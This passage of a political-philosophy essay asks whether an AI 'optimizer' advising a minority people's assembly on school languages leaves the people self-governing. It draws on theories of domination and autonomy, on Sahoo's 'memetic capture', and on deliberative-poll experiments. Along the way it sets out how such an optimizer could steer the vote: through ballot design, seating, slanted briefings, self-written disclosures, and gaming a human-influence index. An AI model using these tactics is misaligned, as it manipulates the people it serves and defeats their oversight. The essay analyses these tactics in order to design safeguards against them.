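| Effective participation | Members have adequate and equal chances to raise questions and state their preferences | Agenda, information |
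| Enlightened understanding | Members have adequate and equal chances, in the time available, to find out which choice would serve them best | Information |
| Inclusion | The deciding body includes nearly every adult subject to its decisions | Forum |
| Voting equality | Every member's vote has equal weight at the decisive stage | Forum |

The requirement that members control the agenda would constrain the secretariat most. Dahl allowed a people to delegate decisions as long as it could take them back, so the secretariat may draft the ballot if delegates can change it. If delegates cannot change the ballot, they have given up control of the agenda, even if they once agreed to the arrangement.

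The exam trial shows how much looser the requirement about understanding is. Every delegate saw the full results, so they all had an equal chance to understand. Whether that chance was adequate depends on how much it mattered that nobody had asked about grandparents.

Inclusion and voting equality do little about the way organisers group people. In the five stacked councils, nine supporters of Switch out of 25 carried the policy, although every delegate had a seat and a vote. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, discusses a formal definition of equal influence by the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Two voters have equal influence if each has the same chance of deciding the outcome when all patterns of other votes are equally likely. In the councils, a delegate decides the outcome if the other four members of their council split evenly and the other four councils do too:

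> 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, or about 14%.

All 25 delegates formally have this chance, including the 16 who are certain to lose. Kolodny concedes that the assumption about voting patterns is unrealistic and that a society full of gerrymandered districts could meet the definition. So equal votes are not enough if the secretariat can rearrange the voters.

### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit is concerned with that kind of standing power. In the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave can act only with the master's permission. On this view, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. *Non-domination* means not being subject to such power.

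Pettit defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit mentions agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, and counts deception and manipulation as misrepresentation, so the definition covers steering through the agenda and much steering through information. It does not mention steering through the forum, but a secretariat that seats the opponents of Switch where their votes cannot matter has in effect removed their option of stopping it.

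A dominator also has to know that it has the power. It is unclear whether a system that has merely learned in training to slant its briefings would count as knowing this. But the company that runs the system could find out, and would then hold the power itself.

Pettit assumes that domination matters because of what it does to individuals. Iris Marion Young extended the idea to peoples in *Two Concepts of Self-Determination* (2001). Young argued that outsiders may not interfere arbitrarily with a people's self-government, but that those affected by its actions have a claim to negotiate with it on fair terms. One of Young's examples was the Skull Valley Band of Goshute in Utah, whose plan to store nuclear waste on its reservation alarmed people living nearby. Young criticised the older view that a people is self-determining if it rules its own territory and outsiders stay out, because peoples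 affect one another and a rule of mutual non-interference can leave weaker ones open to domination by stronger ones.

This requirement suits cultures better than a ban on all outside influence. Employers in the nearby town could reasonably tell the assembly what the people's children need to know, and the ministry could bargain over what it pays for, but neither could decide the school question for the members.

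### An optimizer that never steers and one with permission

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a stricter ideal. For them, freedom requires the absence of constraints, justified or not, both as things are and as they might have been. *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016) explains that they include justified constraints because they think a theory of freedom should identify whatever needs justification. On this view, a convicted thief in a fairly run prison is still unfree, and the state still owes a justification for the imprisonment.

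The theories lead to different conclusions about the secretariat. Suppose it has the power to choose the ballot, the briefings and the seating, but for 20 years it has offered every option, reported every finding and drawn lots for seats. Or suppose that the delegates, tired of their majority cycle, vote 70 to 20 to let the secretariat cut each ballot to two options. It offers Switch and Keep, and Switch wins. The delegates may be able to withdraw this permission at any meeting, or they may have granted it permanently.

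| Are the members free? | Could steer, never does | Steers with permission they can withdraw | Steers with permanent permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-domination | No | Yes | No |
| Independence | No | No | No |

The first column is based on an image from Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, compared freedom to having every door open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. People who walk through may never notice the doorkeeper, but they depend on his goodwill. Delegates with a scrupulous secretariat depend on its goodwill in the same way.

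The middle column depends on who controls the restriction. Pettit thinks the main theories agree that a hindrance does not reduce a person's freedom if it is subject to that person's own will. Merely welcoming a hindrance does not change its effect on freedom. The restriction is therefore the delegates' own if they can restore the full ballot whenever they like, but if they cannot, approving of it does not make them any freer.

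List and Valentini would still count the two-option ballot as a constraint, which seems right from the point of view of the 20 delegates who voted against it. They make a similar argument against Pettit. Almost every democratic decision goes against somebody's declared interests, so they think republicans can call such decisions non-dominating only by judging some interests more legitimate than others. Pettit denies that the theory depends on such a judgment, because by "arbitrary" power he means unchecked power, whether or not its use is justified.

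Under Pettit's *tough-luck test*, the losers of a vote should have good reason to think that they were unlucky and that the result did not depend on a hostile or indifferent will. A result can pass the test even if officials were hostile, as long as the system working properly would have produced the same result without their hostility. In the three-way cycle, no result meets this condition, because each policy wins under some order of voting. If the secretariat chose the order, it could not tell the elders that they would have lost anyway. If the delegates drew lots for the order, each policy would have a one-in-three chance of winning, and the losers would have lost by chance.

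In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) criticise the robustness requirement. They argue that List and Valentini's ideal leaves nobody free to do anything, since a passer-by with a kitchen knife could stop anyone from acting at any moment. Applied to peoples, the objection would be that a neighbouring army could always close their schools. Carter and Shnayderman prefer to weigh possible interference by its probability. They also think Pettit's view faces a version of the problem, because some group could always seize the state.

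Pettit answers a related objection from Kolodny by distinguishing an agent that can interfere now from the possibility that such an agent might appear. Only the existing agent dominates. The secretariat exists and already has the power to interfere, so the dispute matters less for the schools than for the theory. The probability that it will interfere is also not negligible if steering the assembly from Bilingual to Switch would save it 10 million a year. Carter and Shnayderman quote Matthew Kramer's advice that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to prevent the build-up of power, and a republican designer would also try to prevent it.

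### A language can disappear without a culprit

None of this settles what to say when no agent wants Switch. *Cultural Domination* (Besch, Kincaid and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a minority language might vanish. In the first, a government bans it from schools. In the second, children grow up preferring the majority's language because they hear it in films and music and associate it with the lives they want. The volume's editors see cultural change in both cases and describe the second as cultural *dominance*, but leave open whether it also involves *domination*.

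Theorists of domination disagree about who or what can dominate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Frank Lovett, in a chapter of *Cultural Domination*, accepts that people can suffer domination in how they express their culture, and that a culture can help some people dominate others, but he would not apply the word to impersonal cultural patterns that disadvantage certain groups. Heiner Koch argues in the same volume that domination without masters exists. *On Domination and Subordination*, a colloquium paper, also defends a wider conception, drawing on feminist, decolonial and other work that describes power as more diffuse than one agent's ability to interfere with another.

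Mira Bachvarova and Margaret Moore think that some conceptions of domination make it clear who dominates but obscure the structures that allow it, and that others do the reverse. An assembly that looked only for a culprit would overlook the quality of the majority-language software, while one that looked only at the software might fail to ask who had decided not to build any in the ancestral language.

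Tarun Menon's chapter offers a way to make the question more precise. In Besch and colleagues' summary, Menon builds a causal model that includes cultural explanations of people's behaviour but excludes physical and other social constraints, then asks when a causal pattern characteristic of domination appears in it. In the schools, one could provide equally good software in both languages and see whether the children still drift away from the ancestral one. If they stop, the cause was largely material, and money can fix it. If they continue, the cause lies in what the languages mean to them, though showing that anyone or anything dominates them would take a further argument.

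The members can complain without first winning that argument. Pettit allows that an injustice may have no offender, and that the right party to address may be a bystander who can correct it. The children's drift would give the members grounds to ask the ministry or the optimizer's supplier for better tools, without having to prove that either had meant to harm the language. This seems more useful than deciding how broadly to define "domination", and it avoids treating a child's wish to understand a film as a symptom of oppression.

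### Five powers that members can try out

Non-domination depends on what would happen if the members tried to overrule the secretariat, so the natural way to check for it is to have them try. The accounts above suggest five powers that members should hold.

| Members can | A trial in the assembly | How the power can be hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Add options | Ten delegates put Bilingual on a ballot of Switch and Keep | The secretariat rules the motion out of order |
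| Call another forum | Opponents of Switch in the five councils call a vote of all 25 delegates | Only officers may call one |
| Commission an inquiry | The elders hire someone to ask about grandparents | The report arrives after the vote |
| Reverse a decision | A school returns to the ancestral language for a term | There are too few teachers |
| Refuse the optimizer's help | The assembly meets once without the secretariat | Nobody else has the records or can draft a motion |

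Each power blocks a method of steering that worked earlier. For example, the right to add options would let the delegates restore the policy of 15 lessons and 24% of the budget, which all 90 of them preferred to the result of the three-step agenda. This right would not break the cycle among the school policies, so the delegates would still need to draw lots for the order of voting.

Rules for reversing a decision are harder to get right. If any majority can reopen the question at once, the assembly can move from Keep to Switch, from Switch to Bilingual and from Bilingual back to Keep, each time by 60 votes to 30, and the schools will never have a stable policy. Requiring more than 60 votes would stop this, but it would also lock in whichever policy the secretariat got passed first. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed review, say every five years, with the voting order drawn again each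 time.

The members must also still be able to carry out a reversal. Suppose 40 teachers can teach in the ancestral language when the assembly adopts Switch, and 8% of those remaining leave each year without being replaced. About 17 will be left after ten years and 8 after 20. The people would still have the formal right to go back to Keep, but to remain able to use it, they would have to pay for some training in a language that their schools no longer used.

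Only members should have the right to call another forum. Otherwise the optimizer could keep putting the same question to them, as the Indian state's mining company tried to do at Niyamgiri.

Refusing help can also be harder than it looks, because members have to refuse together. Pettit makes this point about despotism, in reply to the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that a people could bring down a despot simply by withdrawing their obedience. Pettit calls this a fallacy because each person obeys in the expectation that others will, and nobody has a shared plan for stopping together. Likewise, each of the 90 delegates could stop consulting the secretariat, but the assembly as a body could not do without it unless everyone already knew who would draft the motions and keep the records. The power to refuse therefore depends on a standing plan and some practice in using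 it.

### Consent and design principles compared

International law already gives some peoples part of this protection. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, includes a right to establish and control schools that teach in a people's own language. It also says states must consult indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. UN bodies usually take "free" to exclude manipulation as well as coercion, "prior" to mean well before the decision, and "informed" to cover the likely effects. Paul Patton's chapter in *Cultural Domination* argues that the Declaration's cultural provisions reflect a long history of colonisers dominating indigenous cultures.

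Consent protects the forum and the information more than it protects the agenda. A people that can only accept or reject somebody else's proposal is in the position of the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. That was how a proposer could cut 27 ancestral-language lessons a week to 3 when the median delegate wanted 15. If members can add their own option, somebody proposes 15 and it beats both 27 and 3. A 2018 study by the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples interprets consent as part of a broader right to influence the outcome of decisions, which would come closer to the power to add options.

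States also dispute whether consent amounts to a veto. The Declaration's wording obliges them to seek consent, and some governments have concluded that they may go ahead without it. The text does not say whether a people can withdraw consent later, so the power to reverse a decision would also add to what the Declaration provides.

Recent proposals for AI in deliberation start with what designers should do. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) recommend four principles: preserve citizens' agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and inclusiveness, and assist active citizens without replacing them. They say a technology violates agency if it distorts the information people need, limits their options without their knowledge, or pushes them towards a conclusion. They would keep some distance between language models and formal decisions. Their safeguards include offering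 several options instead of one recommendation, having people validate what an AI system writes, and making its help optional.

The last safeguard matches the power to refuse help. Requiring several options is weak protection, because 32 drafts that all adopt Switch would count as several options. The words "without their knowledge" also leave a gap, since the secretariat could openly announce a two-option ballot and give a plausible reason. Enríquez and colleagues recognise the general problem that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works. They come closest to giving members power when they describe existing platforms. Communities can adapt, audit and govern the tools on Deliberation.io, and organisations that use Decidim help to decide how it develops. Arrangements like these let members change a system that breaks the principles instead of relying on its designers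 to honour them.

### Who decides how to decide

If members control their procedures, they must choose them by some procedure, and the secretariat could steer that choice too. The delegates might vote on whether to draw lots for the order of voting, but somebody has to draft that motion and decide when to hold the vote.

The question of who may vote is the hardest version of this problem, because a group cannot vote on its own membership until it has members. Suppose the people has 90 delegates at home and 30 in the nearby town, and must decide whether those 30 may vote on the schools. The home delegates voting alone would exclude the town delegates by 50 to 40, but if the town delegates also voted, and all favored their own inclusion, they would be included by 70 to 50. Either electorate would confirm its own membership, so the secretariat can decide the outcome by choosing which one to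 ask.

Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), examines the popular answer that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote. But nobody can tell who will be affected before knowing what the group will decide, and that depends on who votes and what they vote on. Goodin concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, or nearly everybody. Since a world electorate is impractical, Goodin considers limiting what a smaller group may do to outsiders, or having it compensate them for harm.

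Letting the whole world vote on the invented people's schools would be absurd, and that electorate would probably choose Switch. The principle that everyone affected should vote can therefore destroy a minority's self-government, even though it sounds more democratic than any alternative. An optimizer could invoke the principle honestly, because the result does affect majority-language taxpayers and employers. A people has to start from a membership it did not choose by vote, usually an inherited one, and be willing to hear claims from those left out.

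Because of the regress, no procedure can be independent of earlier ones, but some are harder to capture than others. Members can set the rules before anyone knows which policy those rules will favour, choose by lot where no rule is clearly better, and keep the right to revise the rules later. To succeed for long, an optimizer would then have to steer both a decision and every later attempt to change the rules behind it.

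Whoever guards the procedures may also need a guardian, as the state does in republican theory. Pettit addresses this problem by distinguishing collective agents that make plans from teams that follow existing ones. For example, a local council decides how to keep a beach safe in whatever circumstances arise, while the lifesavers it hires have set responses to a few situations, such as a swimmer caught in a rip current. He thinks a people can act as such a team, checking its government through elections and legal challenges without gaining the power to persecute a particular citizen.

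The assembly could put the secretariat under similar limits. The secretariat would have to print every motion that has ten supporters, draw the voting order in public and send each inquiry's report to everyone. A review panel could reopen a ballot if the secretariat had not followed these steps, but could not choose a policy. The limits would have to be tight because, as Pettit notes, even lifesavers would dominate swimmers if they could decide without restriction who was fit to swim. They would also make the optimizer less useful, because much of a capable adviser's value comes from responding to situations that nobody planned for.

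### Elites among the members

Everything so far assumes that "the members" hold the five powers. In practice, particular people use them, and a few families could capture the process without an optimizer. They might decide which motions count as respectful, make their relatives the researchers, and call meetings only when their opponents are away. Every office-holder would still be a member, so the captured process would satisfy a condition that only restricted outsiders.

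An outsider can also exploit such elites. Besch and colleagues describe how the Dutch ruled colonial Java through the existing aristocracy, the priyayi. Commoners had to crouch before the priyayi, and the priyayi had to crouch before the Dutch, who expected them to wear traditional clothes and speak high Javanese. The colonisers kept much of the local culture because they could use it. An optimizer might find it easier to win over a dozen elders than to persuade an assembly, and it could describe this as respect for tradition.

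Lovett's *Cultural accommodation and domination* addresses a worry about minority rights, raised by the political theorist Susan Moller Okin and others, that a state may support injustice when it accommodates cultural practices that involve domination. Intervention also has drawbacks, as a dispute at Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico showed. Under a 1939 rule, the Pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children the rule excluded, sued. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear this kind of claim against the tribe. The ruling protected the Pueblo's self-government but left Martinez without a remedy in those courts.

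Small groups of members should therefore be able to use most of the powers. If adding an option takes 46 votes, any two of the three camps can keep the third's options off the ballot. If it takes ten, each camp can add its own options, and so can dissenters within a camp. The optimizer would then also need only ten friendly delegates to put its own motion on the ballot. This risk seems acceptable because adding an option, unlike removing one, leaves the others in place. But low thresholds will not help members who fear losing their jobs or their relatives' goodwill if they sign. They may also need a secret ballot, some protection against reprisals and a realistic chance to leave.

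### Powers that somebody else grants

Until about 1970, Canada openly tried to assimilate indigenous peoples. It then turned to recognising their cultures, land claims and forms of self-government. In *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), the Yellowknives Dene political theorist Glen Coulthard argues that this recognition largely continued colonial control by other means, because the state still set the terms. In the 1970s, for example, the Dene of northern Canada sought a political relationship that would let them govern their land by their own norms. Federal negotiators preferred land-claim settlements that offered money and title to part of the land, and that fitted the state's development plans.

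Coulthard draws on Frantz Fanon's criticism of Hegel. In Hegel's account of master and slave, each needs the other's recognition, which gives the slave some leverage. Fanon replied that the colonial master wants labour rather than recognition from the slave, and Coulthard adds land, so the master can grant recognition while giving up little. Over time, colonised people may come to identify with the terms on which they are recognised and to value the institutions that keep them subordinate. Coulthard wants indigenous peoples to rebuild their own practices and rely less on the state's approval.

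The argument also raises problems for the five powers. If the optimizer has to verify them, the people must show it motions, votes and commissioned reports, even if they have always settled such matters through long conversations among families. The younger delegates may grow up thinking that self-government consists of passing the optimizer's tests. If the powers exist only because a designer wrote them into the optimizer's objective, the designer can remove them, and would be what Pettit calls a doorkeeper.

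One reply is that peoples can turn granted institutions to their own purposes, as the Navajo did with a council that the United States had set up to approve oil leases. A 1995 study by Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt gives more systematic support for a version of this. They compared Apache and Sioux reservations that had similar constitutions promoted by the federal government. They found that strong central government worked well for the White Mountain Apache, whose political traditions it resembled, and badly for the Oglala Sioux at Pine Ridge, whose traditions it did not. This supports self-government under recognised institutions, but it also supports part of Coulthard's complaint, because the form of government mattered and outsiders had largely supplied it.

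Another reply is that a small people that needs money, legal protection or teachers can rarely refuse recognition in practice. Coulthard accepts that indigenous peoples will keep dealing with the state's law and politics, though with more caution. For the school decision, that would mean letting the people state the five powers in its own terms and keep them in its own law, with enough money and trained people to use them if the optimizer's designer changed the objective.

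## Whether members' approval can certify the process

The five powers take money, trained people and practice to maintain, so a designer might prefer the less demanding check of asking members afterwards whether they stand by the decision. If most endorse Switch, an outsider who insisted the change was not really theirs would sound presumptuous.

An optimizer can obtain approval about as easily as votes. Suppose the assembly has picked Switch from a ballot of Switch and Keep, and the secretariat asks the delegates whether they are glad the assembly didn't choose Keep. The parents and the youngest delegates say yes, so 60 of the 90 approve. If the secretariat had steered the vote to Bilingual or Keep instead, it could also have found 60 delegates to approve of that result by choosing which alternative to mention.

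Questions about fairness have a different weakness, because people can object only to what they have noticed. In Plott and Merlob's experiment, participants had a better opinion of the design that steered them more successfully. A lack of complaints is no better evidence. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that AI systems that moderate discussion to reduce conflict may also remove productive disagreement. A secretariat that moderated debates in this way might therefore receive few complaints whatever it had done.

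### When a person's endorsement counts

Philosophers face the same problem with individuals. Roughly, a person is *autonomous* with respect to a desire or value if it is their own and they can act on it competently. Harry Frankfurt influentially argued that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, meaning that they want it to move them to act. But manipulation can also affect whether they identify with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, oppression may distort people's judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves. Checking those judgments against further judgments leads to an infinite regress.

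Gerald Dworkin tried to stop the regress by requiring *procedural independence*. A person's endorsement counts only if they reached it without influences that subvert their ability to reflect, such as deception or hypnotic suggestion. Reath (1998) points out in *Autonomy, ethical* that this puts no limit on which values people may hold, as long as they accept them on their own, but that the theory must still spell out the conditions. Dworkin has to separate influences that undermine reflection from those that improve it. For the assembly, this is the familiar problem of distinguishing capture from advice.

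In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman offers a more definite test based on an attitude's history. A person is not autonomous with respect to an attitude if learning how it developed would make them disavow it. Christman's example is a woman who had suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and who discovers that this ordeal is the only reason she is devoted to revolutionary activities. If she would now disown her commitment, it was not autonomous. The test concerns her attitude to the commitment rather than to the kidnapping, just as someone may think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

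Christman adds two conditions. People must be able to change the traits they reject, since an addict who sees the addiction clearly but cannot stop is not autonomous. Their reflection must also be free of distorting influences such as drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limited the chance to ask questions.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes a case that challenges any test based on endorsement. Ann is a hard-working philosopher, and Beth is equally talented but more relaxed. Their dean has Beth brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now endorses those values wholeheartedly, and might even thank the dean if she learned the truth. Mele argues that Beth still lacks Ann's autonomy, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.

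This seems right about Beth but is harder to apply to children, who acquire most of their first values before they can assess them. Elders who raise a child in the ancestral language bypass the child's judgment about as much as an optimizer that supplies majority-language cartoons does. If only the cartoons are objectionable, that must be partly because of who is raising the child, which is the subject of Patten's account of control.

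Preferences can also go wrong without a manipulator. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He contrasts these with preferences people reshape deliberately and those they learn from experience. Making the lost option available again can help tell adaptation from learning. Parents might say they prefer majority-language schools after the last ancestral-language school has closed. If a good one reopens and they rush to enrol their children, they had probably adapted to its absence. Parents who have known both kinds of school and still keep their children in the majority-language one may have learned that preference from experience.

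### From a person to a people

A rough adaptation of Christman's test would count Switch as the people's own decision if they would not repudiate it on learning how it came about. But somebody would have to combine the verdicts of 90 delegates, whereas a person who reflects reaches only one, however hesitantly.

Suppose the people repudiate a policy if most delegates, knowing its full history, would prefer another one. Because of the majority cycle, no policy could pass this test, even if the delegates had chosen it by an honest draw. A looser test, repudiating a policy only if it loses to *every* alternative, would pass all three, including the one the secretariat steered them to. So when preferences run in a cycle, majority repudiation cannot distinguish a captured decision from a fair one.

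A group also changes its membership. The woman who learns of the kidnapping is the person it happened to, but the members who look back on Switch may be people whom Switch helped to form. Imagine three adult generations of equal size, and suppose that 60% of those who remember the old schools would repudiate Switch if they knew how it had come about, compared with 10% of those who went to the new ones. After one generation has died and another has grown up, the share falls to

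> (60 + 60 + 10)/3 ≈ 43%.

The majority against Switch has disappeared, although nobody has changed their mind.

Like Christman's person with the strict upbringing, these younger members may sincerely accept how they turned out, and it would be wrong to call them dupes. Their acceptance is good evidence that they can live autonomously under Switch, but a self-determination criterion requires that their grandparents governed the change, and the acceptance is poor evidence of that. An optimizer that may collect approval at any time would therefore benefit from waiting for these younger members' approval.

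Reflection can also damage what it examines. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided that her commitment is stronger than ever, the announcement may shake the relationship. A people that had to reaffirm its language every year might come to think of it as one option among several, which is another reason to prefer a fixed review to constant polling.

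### When the changed culture supplies the standard

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, generalises the problem of the younger members. In memetic capture, AI agents gradually displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and contesting their culture. Culture then no longer mainly serves people or responds to their preferences, and "humans can no longer recognise the displacement as such". This is broader than the sense of capture used for the assembly, because no one has to have chosen the result.

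Sahoo distinguishes three ways AI systems can influence a culture's deliberation. They can produce more of the stories, music and analysis that people consume. They can decide which works reach an audience. They can also replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they value, which Sahoo considers the most profound of the three.

The last part of the definition leads to what Sahoo calls the *reflexivity problem*. People who lose their jobs or their political influence can usually tell. But people judge their culture by standards they got from it, so a gradual change in it may feel to them only like a change in what they want. Sahoo concludes that public comment, boycotts and elections are not enough, because they rely on people recognising what they have lost, and that protection has to be in place before the change begins.

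Sahoo's argument against relying on approval alone is strong, but it overstates how hard it is for members to notice what their culture has lost. By the 1970s, few Māori children in New Zealand spoke Māori. In 1982, Māori communities began opening preschools where older speakers taught the language to the young, and many of the parents involved had grown up speaking mainly English. They could recognise the loss because older speakers were still alive and because their culture had not changed all at once. Sahoo's definition also makes the claim difficult to test. If people complain, capture is incomplete by definition, and if they don't, their silence is what the theory predicts.

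Acting early still requires choosing whose standards count. Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, drawn by lot from each cultural community, with binding authority over classes of AI product before companies release them. These assemblies would judge the future by present values, and Sahoo accepts that organised interests could capture them. An assembly might also legitimately decide to welcome AI into its culture in ways that reduce human influence. Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, and admits that the tension between these two aims cannot be fully resolved.

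### An index of human influence

Sahoo's alternative to asking people whether they have lost influence is to measure it. The proposed index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

> index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity,

where the weights add up to 1 and the citizens' assemblies set them.

| Score | What it measures | How an optimizer could raise it |
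|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans | Have people put their names to its drafts |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what reaches the public that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | Include poor items for editors to reject |
| Participation | Time people spend with one another, as a share of all their social time with people and AI | Hold more meetings to discuss its briefings |
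| Diversity | Variety of AI output compared with the variety of human output, up to a maximum of 1 | Let human output become more uniform |

The index does not depend on anyone's approval, which is an advantage over surveys. It could show, for example, that children's stories now come almost entirely from AI systems, even if every parent were delighted with them. But like Chandler and Lalonde's markers, it would stop being informative once an optimizer tried to raise it.

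Selection would be the easiest score to inflate. Under Sahoo's definition, oversight is meaningful if a person can override the system and the records show that people do so often enough. If the required rate were 10%, the optimizer could offer a school editor 90 texts that serve its objective and ten that are obviously bad. The editor would reject the ten, and the selection channel would get the maximum score.

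The diversity score can improve without any change in what the AI produces. It compares the *entropy* of AI output, a measure of how evenly it is spread over languages, styles and values, with the entropy of human output. Suppose people write half their texts in a majority language and half in a minority language, while the AI writes 90% of its texts in the majority language. Human output then has an entropy of 1 and AI output 0.47, so the score is 0.47. If people later follow the AI and write 90% in the majority language too, the score rises to 1. Sahoo recognises that AI may reduce the diversity of the human baseline, and says the assemblies would then have to recalibrate the minimum score.

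A slow decline would also escape one of the alarms. Under the proposal, regulators must investigate if any score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If the limit were five points, a score could fall by four points a year, or 40 in a decade, without triggering an investigation. A fixed minimum would eventually catch the decline, and Sahoo proposes one for diversity.

Even an accurate index would measure how much AI takes part in a culture, not whether anyone is steering it. The assembly that voted on Switch or Keep would score well because its 90 delegates did all the talking and voting themselves, while a people that used AI to write the first physics textbook in its own language would lose points.

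### Telling the members and asking again

A more direct way to apply Christman's test is to tell members how someone arranged the process, then ask them again. For the exam trial, an auditor could tell the delegates that the secretariat had designed the study to favour Switch and had not looked at children's ties with their grandparents.

The auditor would need comparison groups, because some people change their minds anyway and others may turn against Switch only to punish the secretariat. Suppose the auditor randomly divides the delegates into three groups of 30. The first group learns about the trial, the second learns that the secretariat overcharged for printing, and the third learns nothing new. If 12 delegates in the first group, 17 in the second and 18 in the third then support Switch, the news about overcharging made little difference and the facts about the trial apparently made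 more. But chance alone would produce a gap as large as 12 to 18 about one time in five, so an assembly of 90 could detect only large effects.

If delegates turn against Switch once they learn of the steering, their earlier approval depended on not knowing about it. If they don't, the steering may not have mattered, or it may have influenced them in a way that disclosure doesn't undo. The exam trial influences perfectly rational delegates in this way.

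The auditor also cannot detect steering through the forum from individual answers. No delegate would change their opinion of Switch after learning about the seating plan of the five stacked councils. The auditor would have to hold another vote without the seating plan or, if the ballot had only two options, with the missing option added.

The optimizer's best defence would be to write the disclosure itself. It could admit something trivial, bury the important fact in 200 pages, or wait until the teachers had gone. It could also use the test to undermine decisions it disliked. After a fair vote for Keep, it could search the records for irregularities, which any real assembly will have, and announce them until the members agreed to vote again. Someone independent needs to write the follow-up questions too, since a survey can influence the people who answer it.

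### Running separate forums

An auditor can compare forums with different agendas instead of asking members what they think of the process. Suppose the auditor divides the assembly into three forums, each with ten delegates drawn by lot from each camp, and gives each forum a different two-option ballot. One forum will choose Switch, one Bilingual and one Keep, each by 20 votes to 10. The members would see at once that the choice of options on the ballot was deciding the result.

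A difference like this shows that the agenda matters, but not that anybody has exploited it. Forums with the same agenda can also diverge, because a few early remarks may influence everything that follows. To study this, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed the names under which online jurors saw one another, so that a jury could deliberate again without realising it had met before. The auditor should therefore run at least two forums on each agenda to see how much results vary under the same agenda.

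Agreement between forums would show that the result did not depend on which of the auditor's agendas a forum used, but it would not reveal influences that all the forums shared. An optimizer could defeat the comparison by giving every forum the same slanted briefing, or by proposing agendas that looked different but led to the same result.

A real experiment shows that the timing of the comparison also matters. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a weekend Deliberative Poll on two local issues in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the 16 discussion groups, chosen by lot, began with the airport, and the other half began with whether towns should share some of their tax revenue. The researchers measured support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control on a scale from −1 to 1.

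| Issue discussed first | Before | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

After one session the two halves were on opposite sides, but they nearly agreed once everyone had discussed both issues. An auditor who stopped at the midpoint would have concluded that the order of topics determined opinion. The final result is reassuring about the order of *discussion*, but the participants were not eliminating options in a series of votes, so we can infer little from it about the tricks that work on the assembly.

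Farrar and colleagues also explain why such comparisons are uncommon. If organisers give some groups a different kind of deliberation, only part of the sample gets the best kind, which leaves fewer people from whom to estimate informed opinion. The researchers avoided this problem by letting everyone discuss both issues. The assembly could do the same by having every forum vote on all three ballots, in different orders, before any result took effect.

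### Keeping some members out of reach

An auditor can also compare members whom the process reached with members whom it did not. The best real examples are Deliberative Polls with control groups. At America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, 523 American voters completed a long weekend of discussion, while a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but took no part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republican participants' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and their support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%.

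Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals, while the control group hardly changed. They also averaged participants' views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average position | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
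| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The control group makes it very likely that the weekend caused the immediate changes. It does not show whether the organisers steered those changes, because a slanted briefing would have produced the same difference between the groups. The organisers had experts with opposing views check the materials, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Those checks are good practice, but the participants' answer is another form of approval.

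Compared with the control group, the changes in opinion had largely disappeared after ten months, but this reversal does not show which opinions were authentic either. Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not undermine the exercise, because the purpose was to find out what people think just after weighing the arguments. The reversal would matter more to a people that had closed its ancestral-language schools on the basis of such opinions.

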